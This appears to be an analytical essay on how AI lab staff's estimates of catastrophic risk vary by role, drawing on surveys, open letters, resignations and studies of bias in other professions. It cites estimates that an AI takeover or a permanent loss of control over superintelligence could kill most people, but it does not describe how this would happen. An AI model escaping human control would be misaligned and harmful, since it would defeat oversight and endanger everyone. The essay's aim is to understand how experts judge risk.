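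If 200 of 1,000 capabilities researchers put the risk at 20% and the other 800 put it at 2%, the average across all 1,000 is 5.6%. If one in five of the more worried group answers a survey but only one in 20 of the rest do, the survey receives 40 answers from each group. Its average is then 11%, almost double the average across all 1,000, even though every respondent answered truthfully.

Nonresponse bias may differ by role. Almost everyone on a safety team is interested in AI risk, so worried and unworried members may be about equally likely to reply. If the only capabilities researchers who reply are the worried ones, the survey will make the two teams look more alike than they are. It could instead exaggerate the difference if worried capabilities researchers fear that a colleague will recognise their answers.

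Surveys that find respondents through published papers can also miss people at frontier labs, which keep much of their most valuable work secret. Someone who has spent three years on pretraining may not appear on a list of recent authors. The UCL team drew its names from a website where researchers post papers before formal publication, partly because the site is popular with researchers at companies. That would help the team reach company staff who publish, but not those whose employers won't let them.

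A company can poll all its staff, as Anthropic's poll shows, but employees are then giving their answers to their employer. They can comfortably tell Anthropic that AI will soon make great discoveries. They might be more reluctant to say that the company's main project has a 30% chance of killing everybody, even if the form promises anonymity. Members of small teams have particular reason to doubt that promise, because a manager who sees one very high estimate from a team of eight may be able to guess who gave it.

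### Why a gap at one moment can't identify its cause

Even if a lab overcame these problems and found a gap between its safety staff and its capabilities researchers, one survey couldn't show whether their views already differed when they joined or diverged afterwards. Pew Research Center found that male AI experts were more optimistic about AI than female ones, and 81% of the UCL respondents were men. If the lab's capabilities teams had a higher proportion of men than its safety team, that might explain part of the gap. Age, nationality and education could have similar effects. Researchers can adjust for characteristics they have recorded, but the most important one is probably how worried each person was before joining, which a one-off survey can measure only by asking people to remember.

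Comparing new hires with long-serving staff would help a little. If safety staff in their first month averaged 18% and new capabilities researchers 12%, the gap would be 6 points. If the averages among people who had stayed for three years were 20% and 8%, the gap would be 12. The jobs may have widened the gap, but it could also be wider because the most worried capabilities researchers resigned, even if nobody changed their mind. The lab may also have hired a different sort of person three years earlier, when it was smaller and its shares were worth less.

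Researchers could improve the design by asking people to estimate catastrophic risk before they start work, repeating the question every year, and continuing to ask those who leave. Anthropic reached more than 1,300 employees in four days, so the practical obstacles at a large lab look modest. The company would need to add a question about catastrophic risk, record broad roles, and let an outside group hold the individual answers. It would also need to be willing to publish an average p(doom) for its own staff, which journalists would quote and lawyers might use against it.

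Researchers would learn little about executives even from a survey like this. A lab has only a handful of founders and senior officers, too few for a meaningful average, and their anonymity would be almost impossible to guarantee. The surveys of paper authors include executives only by chance, if at all. Researchers therefore have to rely on what executives have said over time under their own names.

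## What staff said when they signed letters, joined or left

Signed letters, resignations and job moves can partly make up for the missing surveys, because people act under their own names and often give their job titles. They can also hurt their own interests by doing so, since quitting with a warning means giving up a salary and signing a public letter may annoy a manager. If the three groups respond to their incentives, safety staff should be the most eager to sign warnings, capabilities researchers should be the least eager, and executives should sign mainly when a proposal would also bind their rivals.

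### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of several frontier labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

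The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. The statement doesn't mention extinction or give any probability. Someone with a p(doom) of 1% and someone at 50% could both sign it, so readers can infer little about a person's estimate from a signature.

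In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz says the letter was deliberately vague and thinks a call to "stop" would have lost many signatories. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accused the signatories of "softpedaling". They had written that a good future "is not guaranteed", but he says experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%. He assumed that the companies' communications teams had fought over the wording. If he's right, the text reflects what employers would tolerate as well as what their staff believed.

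Seventy signatories added their own comments, which can be roughly compared with the agreed text. None gave a probability of catastrophe. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. But Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, thought deliberate pacing might never be necessary, and Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet.

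The comments don't vary consistently by role. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, has a job similar to Clyde's but wrote only that rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society". Zachary Kenton, who leads an oversight team at Google, called oversight a tractable problem that needs more research and time. Either a wish for a bigger budget or a sincere belief in the work could explain his comment. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, made one of the bleakest comments, calling it "insane and suicidal" to build AI smarter than humans when nobody knows how to control it.

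Five of the comments were anonymous. If people had toned down their remarks for fear of their employers, the anonymous commenters should sound more alarmed than the others. Five comments are too few to show a pattern, but one Anthropic employee wrote of being terrified by society's lack of preparation, while someone at Meta thought people had exaggerated the models' hacking abilities.

### Who signed it

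By the end of the first day, 1,134 people had signed the statement, 867 by name and 267 anonymously, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted online in *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included 533 staff from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing. Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that the total had grown to about 1,400 by September.

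Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, divided slightly later counts by the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. He estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are rough because LinkedIn profiles can be out of date. Trask used 10,473 employees for OpenAI, but the company averaged only about 4,000 in 2025. If it still had 4,000, the 350 signatures he counted would be 8.8%, close to Anthropic's share. OpenAI has probably grown since then, so the true figure may be between 3.3% and 8.8%. Trask's total of 10,219 for Google is far too small to cover the whole company, yet the signatories include someone from Google Cloud.

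Job titles reveal less about roles than one might hope. This is how the 867 named signatories described themselves, with a few borderline cases that someone else might classify differently:

| What the title shows | Signatories | Share of those named |
|---|---|---|
| Executive | 15 | 2% |
| Safety work | 38 | 4% |
| Capabilities work | 27 | 3% |
| Another job | 111 | 13% |
| A generic title, such as "Member of Technical Staff" | 293 | 34% |
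| No title | 383 | 44% |

More than three quarters gave either no title or one that doesn't reveal what they do. Joseph, for example, appears as a "Member of Technical Staff", and only his comment shows that he runs Anthropic's pretraining. Coxon, also a pretraining researcher, signed without a title.

The 38 safety staff outnumber the 27 capabilities researchers, although labs probably employ far more people in capabilities. If a lab had five capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, these totals would make safety staff about seven times as likely to sign. Their incentives could explain this, but so could selection, since worried people are more likely to take safety jobs. Safety staff may also be more likely to mention their specialty when they sign a letter about risk, which would exaggerate the difference.

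The only chief executives among the named signatories were Amodei and Tantum Collins, who runs the AI company Inherent. Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, Zuckerberg and Musk were not on the list. But the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, as did several of Anthropic's co-founders, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He also said he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI. His missing signature is therefore weak evidence that he disagreed.

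Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, TIME reported. That statement described a much worse danger but proposed no particular policy, whereas the 2026 signatories wanted governments to develop tools that could one day slow the companies down. Altman had told Congress in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades labs on safety. His record suggests that executives' support for a policy depends at least partly on how much it would harm their companies.

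The 2026 proposal put a fairly small burden on the labs, because it wouldn't slow anyone down immediately and any later slowdown would be meant to cover their competitors too. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI also had little reason to fear punishment for supporting something their employers had endorsed. At Anthropic, where the chief executive's name was near the top of the list, some may have felt pressure to sign. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many staff took the danger seriously enough to want preparations, but they reveal little about whether those staff would contradict their employers.

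### The letters of 2024

Staff took a bigger risk with two letters in 2024. *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks*, by Robins-Early, describes the June letter, in which 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind complained of a lack of safety oversight in the industry and called for a "right to warn" about AI and better protection of whistleblowers.

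That September, more than 100 current and former employees of frontier labs urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign Senate Bill 1047, which he later vetoed. They argued that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons, and that companies could reasonably test for such dangers. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, so their staff who signed were publicly contradicting their employers. Signing was less awkward for Anthropic's employees because the company had said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

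This letter shows that a commercial stake doesn't always silence people, even on a bill their employer is fighting. But many signatories had already left their companies and had less to lose, and 100 people were a tiny fraction of the workforce. Those who opposed the bill, or who supported it but feared for their careers, didn't sign.

### The statements of September 2026

Coxon announced his resignation in a seven-post thread on X on September 8. He was 27 and planned to leave the industry altogether, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. He wrote that many OpenAI employees hadn't really understood the stakes, while those at Anthropic had, but felt they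 had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. This is one person's impression, but it supports the idea that views of the danger vary between employers as well as between roles.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he quit Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, or become his to keep. He said he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owned OpenAI shares, though, so the slowdown he wanted could cost him money. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually make it do so.

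Hubinger replied within hours that Coxon was right, and estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team according to Fortune (2026), wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

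Staff at OpenAI joined the discussion. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling for "extreme caution", and mentions two OpenAI safety employees who said in a personal capacity that labs should slow down. All three of the Anthropic colleagues who backed Coxon worked on safety. This would be expected from their incentives, but they also knew the subject best and had the least to explain to their teammates. However, the person who started the discussion was a capabilities researcher, and Pachocki helps to run a lab whose main business is building more powerful models.

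Anthropic had issued no corporate response when The Next Web published its article the next day. A spokesperson later said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks", according to City AM. The spokesperson also said the world would benefit if companies could agree on a lawful, verifiable way to pace the release of powerful models.

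On September 12 Amodei published his essay calling for slower development of frontier AI. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". As paddo points out, the two men agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, while Amodei wrote that pacing didn't mean halting training or technical progress.

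More lab employees spoke publicly later that month, in videos collected by the nonprofit Palisade Research. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* describes one in which Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said nobody knew whether AI would cure cancer, take every job or kill everyone. Participants also said that labs celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. If they're right, capabilities researchers gain status for speed, and safety staff get less recognition for raising alarms than the budget argument assumes.

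### How the company's wording differed from its staff's

| Speaker | Role at Anthropic | Description of the danger | View of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Pretraining researcher, resigning | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Irresponsible |
| Hubinger | Head of alignment science | Above 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade | Trying its best, but without a plan for superintelligence |
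| Marks | Safety researcher | Extinction possible within a few years | Pushing ahead partly because of commercial pressure |
| Spokesperson | Speaks for the company | "Unprecedented risks", alongside benefits | Has some of the industry's strongest safeguards |
| Amodei | Chief executive | Agrees with Coxon more than he disagrees | Should help to pace the frontier |

The spokesperson's statement was much milder than what Anthropic's safety researchers wrote that week. "Unprecedented risks" could mean lost jobs or computer viruses, and a reader who saw only that phrase wouldn't know that the company's head of alignment science considered extinction a serious possibility. But the statement isn't false, and it doesn't contradict Hubinger, since much of it is about safeguards on existing models and he was worried about superintelligence. A company also can't easily adopt one employee's probability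 estimate as its own, especially weeks before selling shares to the public.

The difference also doesn't show that any individual said something they didn't believe. Coxon came closer to alleging this when he claimed that executives soften their words in public. According to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Marks added that more senior employees are generally more worried. Senior employees tend to own more shares, so if he's right, it's hard to argue that a bigger financial stake makes people complacent. However, they may have joined early because they were already worried, and they probably see more evidence from unreleased models. Marks was describing his impression of other people's views, not poll results.

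Lab employees may have become more willing to speak that week without becoming more worried. Paddo notes that Mowshowitz called the replies a preference cascade, in which people reveal opinions they had kept quiet once they see others doing so. Lichtenberg raises the possibility of what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, so beliefs change as well as statements. The excitement can't have produced Hubinger's estimate, because he had already published similar probabilities for several causes of catastrophic misalignment. For people with no earlier record, it's impossible to tell whether their beliefs changed or only their willingness to speak.

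Amodei's reply suggests that if commercial pressure distorts an executive's judgement, it may affect his opinion of remedies such as a temporary ban more than his p(doom). He can agree with a critic about the danger without committing the company to anything, but agreeing to a ban could cost it billions of dollars.

### People who joined

Few people have published risk estimates both before joining a lab and several years afterwards. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies AI risk, published estimates before joining Anthropic that any later ones can be compared with. In a 2021 report, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and the following year he raised this to more than 10%. When he announced in late 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, he still described the risk from the technology as a double-digit probability. He also discussed the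 worry that working there might distort his views.

Joining doesn't seem to have made him avoid the subject. He signed "Pacing the Frontier", and his comment linked to an essay on restraining AI development that he had published in March 2026, a few months into the job. This is reassuring about his freedom to speak but less informative about his beliefs, because any gradual change in them would take longer to appear. It would help if he answered exactly the same question again after several years at the company. A different question might produce a different number even if he hadn't changed his mind.

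Paul Christiano's move to OpenAI's board is harder to interpret. In April 2023, while running a research nonprofit, he estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI. According to Axios, when he joined the board in September 2026 he wrote that if people built superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die.

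That claim is conditional, so it may not be more alarmed than 22%, although it sounds that way. If he thinks there's a 90% chance of losing control if superintelligence arrives without better alignment, and a 25% chance of its arriving that way, the overall risk is about 22%, the same as his earlier takeover estimate. If the second figure is 50%, the overall risk is 45%. His phrase "meaningful risk", quoted by Chivers, could describe either result.

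Christiano also said these things around the time he joined, before the board could have influenced him much, so they are better treated as a new baseline than as evidence of how the post affected his views. They do show that he could join OpenAI's leadership without first softening his public warnings. But he is an unusual case, because OpenAI presumably wanted him for his reputation in safety, which he would have damaged by suddenly becoming optimistic.

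### People who left

Coxon's public wording became much stronger when he left. In July, six weeks earlier, he had signed a statement about a "real risk" that AI progress would outrun human control. In September he wrote about everyone dying by the end of the decade. Such a sudden change would fit with the job having held back his words rather than his beliefs. But he didn't write the July statement alone, and more than 1,000 signatories had to accept its wording. He may also have become more worried over the summer. He didn't give a p(doom) in either statement.

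Geoffrey Hinton's departure is a clearer example of a job limiting what someone could say. Lichtenberg recounts that Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. But Hinton had also changed his mind about general AI, which he had once thought was decades away and by then expected sooner. Progress in AI could explain that change even if his new independence had no effect on his beliefs.

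Daniel Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* in June 2024, two months after leaving OpenAI, that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. That is far above most public estimates from lab staff. He had left because he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, so he must already have been very worried, and the figure doesn't show that OpenAI had suppressed his estimate. After "Pacing the Frontier" came out, he revised his probabilities for several possible futures and, according to Mowshowitz, became substantially more hopeful that people would choose wisely. Kokotajlo attributed the revision largely to that day's news, and partly to other evidence from the previous two months.

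Former employees have their own incentives. Someone who starts a nonprofit to warn about AI needs people to keep seeing the danger as important, and someone who publicly quit over safety may be embarrassed to say later that the risk was small. Others keep shares in their former lab or hope to work at a lab again. Jan Leike criticised OpenAI's priorities when he resigned in 2024 and then moved to Anthropic, so he still had a stake in the industry.

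The larger problem is that the public hears only from some leavers. Suppose 1,000 people work at a lab. One hundred put the risk from AI at 30% and the other 900 put it at 5%, so the average is 7.5%. In one year, a tenth of each group leaves for ordinary reasons. The 100 leavers also average 7.5%, but only the ten who put the risk at 30% announce their views. Anyone who relies on public resignations would think that people leaving the lab put the risk at 30%.

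If worry also makes people more likely to quit, the sample is even less representative. Lichtenberg counts only about five notable safety-related departures or joint statements from frontier labs between 2023 and September 2026, while these companies employed thousands of people. The resignations are valuable as testimony about what the leavers saw and heard, but they can't show what a typical capabilities researcher or safety employee believes.

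### What OpenAI's exit agreements kept out of the record

Some former OpenAI staff may have stayed silent because of a contract. Until 2024, OpenAI tied their equity to a non-disparagement clause and barred them from revealing that the clause existed. Readers therefore could not tell whether former employees were quiet because they were satisfied or because they had signed.

Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. His willingness to lose that much makes it hard to dismiss his warnings as insincere. It also makes him unrepresentative, because someone with children, debts or milder doubts might reasonably have signed. The agreements would have silenced moderate critics most effectively, since only people with very strong objections would accept such a loss. The remaining public critics would then sound more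 extreme than the average employee who left unhappy.

After journalists revealed the terms in May 2024, OpenAI told current and former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whatever agreements they had signed. It also began releasing former staff from the clause. US senators later asked whether the company would give up other ways of penalising critics, such as barring them from company-arranged share sales. OpenAI repeated that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, but didn't answer the question about sales. That question matters because shares in a private company are of limited use to someone who can't sell them.

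The change in terms would allow a more careful comparison than the one between people who quit and people who stay. Researchers could compare what employees who left OpenAI before May 2024 said about its handling of risk before and after the company released them from the agreements. These people no longer worked there in either period, so a sudden increase in criticism would suggest that the agreements had discouraged it, rather than that new experiences in the job had prompted it. Researchers would have to allow for the publicity around the change, which may also have encouraged people to speak.

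## Evidence from other professions on whether a job changes risk estimates

No lab has randomly assigned its staff to safety or capabilities work, so any gap between the two groups' risk estimates could have existed before they took their jobs. Researchers in other fields have randomly assigned people to a side and then compared their estimates. In such experiments, both groups should start with the same average beliefs, so selection can't explain a gap that opens afterwards.

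### Forensic experts and the side that hired them

American courts often hear from psychologists and psychiatrists, usually hired by one side, about how dangerous an offender is. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013), a post on a legal blog, gives three reasons such experts might favour their client. The experts may be "hired guns" who say what the client wants, they may favour their own side without noticing, or the lawyer may have picked them because they already held a convenient fringe view. These correspond to reporting shift, belief shift and selection, respectively.

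Real trials mix all three, because lawyers look for experts who are likely to support them (*Predicting Sexual Crime*, Association for Psychological Science). To remove this selection, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, 2013) deceived 108 practising experts by telling some that they were consulting for the prosecution and others for the defence. All of them scored offenders from the same case files on two standard risk scales.

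Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they worked for the defense. The largest gap between the two sides' averages was 0.85 standard deviations. With a gap that size, if the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

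These experts had no shares in their client and had only just begun working for it, so even a weak tie was enough to move their scores. The scales also gave them a fixed set of items to score, which people estimating p(doom) don't have, and that probably leaves more room for bias in their estimates.

The experiment can't show whether the experts believed their scores. According to the Volokh Conspiracy post, the bias was probably mostly unconscious, though some experts may have deliberately favored the side that hired them. After the study, Murrie and Boccaccini sent the participants their scores, but according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts still thought of bias as other people's problem. If lab employees are similar, asking them whether their job has influenced their views won't reveal much.

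### Debaters who persuaded themselves

*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022), a study of competitive debaters, comes closer to measuring belief. The researchers surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, where the organisers randomly decide who argues for and against each motion. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and, just before speaking, rated how likely various factual statements were to be true. For a motion regretting free movement within the European Union, one statement was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 poll thought Europe's passport-free area did their country more harm than good.

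Before the debaters knew the motion or their side, the two groups' average beliefs were the same. After 15 minutes of preparation they were 7 percentage points apart, as each group's beliefs had shifted towards the facts that would help its case. A comparison with the tournament judges, who had no side, suggested that each group had moved by roughly 3.5 points. An hour of hearing the other side's arguments narrowed the gap only to about 5 points, and most of that gap remained the next day.

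The researchers gave debaters a chance of winning a prize for each answer, and honest answers made that chance as high as possible. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 didn't shrink the gap in factual beliefs. This is weaker evidence of sincerity than it sounds, because the payment would have discouraged big lies but given debaters little reason to avoid small ones. The chance of winning falls with the square of the misreport, so someone who shades an answer by 3.5 points lowers their chance by 0.035², or about 0.12 percentage points, which is worth six cents when the prize is €50.

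Still, the debaters had little to gain by slanting their survey answers. After the debate, they also credited the other side with a slightly larger share of the good arguments than before, which people unwilling to admit defeat wouldn't do. A shift in their beliefs more likely explains most of the gap.

The gap in factual beliefs was about 4 points among more experienced debaters and 10 among the others. But experience made no clear difference to how strongly debaters expected teams on their side of the motion to win in other rooms.

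Schwardmann and colleagues trace part of the effect to preparation. Debaters thought of arguments for their own side, then failed to allow for how one-sided that preparation had been. Lab staff could make the same mistake. A safety researcher spends her days looking for ways a model could go wrong, while a pretraining engineer spends his getting models to work, so their views of the danger might diverge even if the company paid them the same and neither owned shares.

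A shift of this size would matter little for most p(doom) figures. Moving from 50% to 57% multiplies the odds by about 1.33. If two people who both believed 15% took opposite sides and their odds ended up differing by that factor, one would say about 13% and the other 17%. Daniel Kokotajlo's 70% and the 5% median in the AI Impacts survey are much further apart. But the debaters had held their positions for only 15 minutes, while lab staff hold theirs for years. The effect also varied widely by topic, and on a motion about using private military companies against terrorism it was more than three times the average.

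### Learning the role before reading the evidence

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) tested whether it matters when people learn their role. They put 94 people into pairs, with one playing the plaintiff in a lawsuit and the other the defendant, and asked both to predict what a judge who had read the same case file would award. Some learned their role before they read the file, and others afterwards.

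The pairs who knew their roles first disagreed much more about the award. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and got results broadly in line with the original, though the effects were about half as large. Schwardmann and colleagues put the various results on a common scale:

| Participants | What they estimated | Effect of the role, in standard deviations |
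|---|---|---|
| 108 forensic experts | An offender's risk | Up to 0.85 |
| 94 bargainers, original experiment | A judge's award | 0.93 |
| Bargainers, replication | A judge's award | 0.39 |
| 473 debaters | Whether convenient facts were true | 0.26 |

The forensic figure comes from Murrie's paper and is the largest of several, not an average. The bargaining figures measure how much further apart the members of a pair were when they knew their roles in advance, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Schwardmann and colleagues found an average effect across their three measures about a fifth as large as in earlier laboratory studies. They suspect the earlier effects were larger because journals prefer to publish striking results and laboratory researchers choose tasks that make it easy for people to persuade themselves. The smaller figures are probably a better guide to what happens at work.

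Legal training doesn't seem to remove self-serving bias. Stark and Milyavsky gave a simulated injury case to 468 students at 12 American law schools. They note that earlier research had found self-serving judgments among both lawyers and law students.

If timing matters in the same way at AI companies, people who studied the arguments before they joined should change their minds less than those who first heard them on the job, though nobody has tested this. Joe Carlsmith, who published a long report on the risk years before he joined Anthropic, would belong to the first group.

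In all three experiments each person had only one side to support, whereas a safety team has reasons both to understate risk and to overstate it. Researchers could adapt Murrie's design to measure the two pressures separately. They could give the same test results from an AI model to several hundred independent safety researchers, telling a third that the developer wanted a review before a launch, telling another third that the results would support a request for more safety funding, and giving the rest no client. The last group would provide the neutral baseline that Murrie's comparison of prosecution with defence lacks.

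### Engineers and managers at NASA

Some organisations have records of what people in different roles estimated, and later events showed whose estimates were closer. These records may reflect the effects of years in a job, which an experiment lasting an afternoon can't show. But the people in them chose their jobs, so selection could again explain the differences between their estimates.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (Feynman, 1986) reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to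 lose only one.

The programme ended in 2011 after 135 flights and two losses, or about 1 in 68. If the chance of loss had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the probability of two or more losses would have been about 39%. At the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. Their estimate was too low by a factor of nearly 1,500, but by only about 1.5 percentage points, so measuring distortion in percentage points would make the error look small.

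Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a failure. NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the company that built the engines, said 1 in 10,000, and engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said 1 in 300. An independent engineer who advised NASA thought it was 1 or 2 in 100. The manufacturer's engineers therefore put the risk about 33 times lower than Marshall's engineers did. Capabilities researchers are more like the Rocketdyne engineers than the managers, because they also assess something they built.

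The main engines never caused the loss of a shuttle. If the independent engineer's estimate was right, the chance of 135 flights without such a loss was at most 26%, compared with 64% under Marshall's estimate of 1 in 300. He therefore probably overestimated the risk, even though he had no product to defend. However, NASA kept improving the engines, so his estimate may have been right for the ones he knew.

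Feynman suggested that the managers either gave their figure to assure the government of NASA's success and keep the money coming, or sincerely believed it because they communicated so poorly with their engineers. Under the first explanation, they reported a lower risk than they believed. The second would be a mistaken belief that might have had more to do with poor information than with money. Feynman also spoke to engineers after the accident, when anybody would have been more pessimistic. But before the accident, NASA had been arguing that the probability of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0", although 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights had failed.

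He also described how NASA's standards slipped. On an earlier flight, hot gas had burned into a rubber seal in a booster rocket, to a depth of a third of the seal's radius. The design didn't allow for any burning, but officials claimed "a safety factor of three" because a seal in a test had failed only when cut a full radius deep. They then treated each successful flight as a reason to accept the same flaw on the next one. A lab's safety team could lower its standards in a similar way if it treated every release without a disaster as evidence that its tests were strict enough.

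Feynman saw no sign in the shuttle's software work of the gradual self-deception he found elsewhere, although managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests. A separate group tested the software as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error as very serious. The software had to be ready for the same launches as the boosters and engines, so pressure from above doesn't have to distort a technical judgement if somebody's job is to find fault with that judgement.

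The comparison with NASA works better for the risk from current models than for p(doom). Engineers could count failed rockets and cracked turbine blades, much as a lab can count how often its current models misbehave. p(doom) can't be estimated this way because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a failure rate.

### Mortgage bankers who bought houses

After the American housing market collapsed in 2007–2008, many people suspected that Wall Street had seen it coming and sold bad mortgages anyway. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested this by looking at what bankers did with their own homes. The sample was 400 mid-level managers who worked on securitisation, the business of bundling mortgages into investments. Most were drawn from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference. Public records showed every house they had bought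 or sold. The study compared them with 400 financial analysts who covered other industries and 400 lawyers who didn't practise property law.

If the mortgage specialists had expected a crash, they would probably have sold houses or at least stopped buying them. In 2005, near the peak, they bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one at a rate of 12 purchases per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 among the analysts and 8 among the lawyers. Only the difference from the analysts was statistically significant. The specialists were also less likely than either group to sell a home that year.

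The mortgage specialists' housing trades lost them money. Cheng and colleagues compared each person's actual returns from 2000 to 2010 with what they would have earned by keeping the houses they started with. By this measure, the specialists did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts. Specialists at firms selling mortgage investments did about 6 points worse than those at firms buying them, although the public most suspected the sellers of knowing better.

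Bonuses explain some of the buying, since the specialists' average recorded income rose from about $246,000 before the boom to $339,000 during it. But people who expected a crash would have bought cheaper houses relative to their income, knowing that their bonuses wouldn't last. On average, the specialists paid 3.4 times their income for a house during the boom, slightly more than the 3.2 times they paid before it.

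The study is good evidence against a reporting shift. These people apparently risked their own money on the optimistic view of housing that their employers were promoting, although Cheng and colleagues couldn't see whether any of them had also bet against housing elsewhere. The study can't show that the job made them optimistic. The pattern fits motivated belief, but people who trusted the housing market may also have been more likely to go into mortgage finance, and even an unbiased analyst might have missed the bubble.

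It would be hard to repeat this test with lab employees. A banker who foresaw the crash could sell his second home before prices fell, but nobody can profit from being right about human extinction. Employees' behaviour would also be hard to interpret, because an engineer who saves nothing for retirement may expect AI either to kill her or to make her rich.

### The missile gap

NASA's managers and the mortgage specialists worked for organisations that benefited from reassurance, so it isn't surprising that they underestimated the risks. A safety team that behaved as the budget-seeking model predicts would benefit from alarm. The closest historical case may be the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. The US Air Force cited the Soviet threat as its reason for wanting 805 of its new Minuteman missiles by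 mid-1964.

In August 1960 the American intelligence agencies couldn't agree on how many launchers the Soviet Union would have by the middle of 1963. A secret estimate, since published in the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, set out three possible programmes, and each agency endorsed the one it found most likely. They revised their forecasts in September 1961, as the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) records:

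| Agency | Forecast for mid-1963, made in August 1960 | Forecast for mid-1963, made in September 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 700 | About 250 |
| CIA | 400 | 75–125 |
| Army and Navy | 200 | 75–125 |

The agencies later estimated that the Soviet Union had 105–120 launchers in service by October 1963 (Office of the Historian, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack*, 1963). In 1960, the Air Force had forecast about six times that number, the CIA between three and four times, and the Army and Navy nearly twice.

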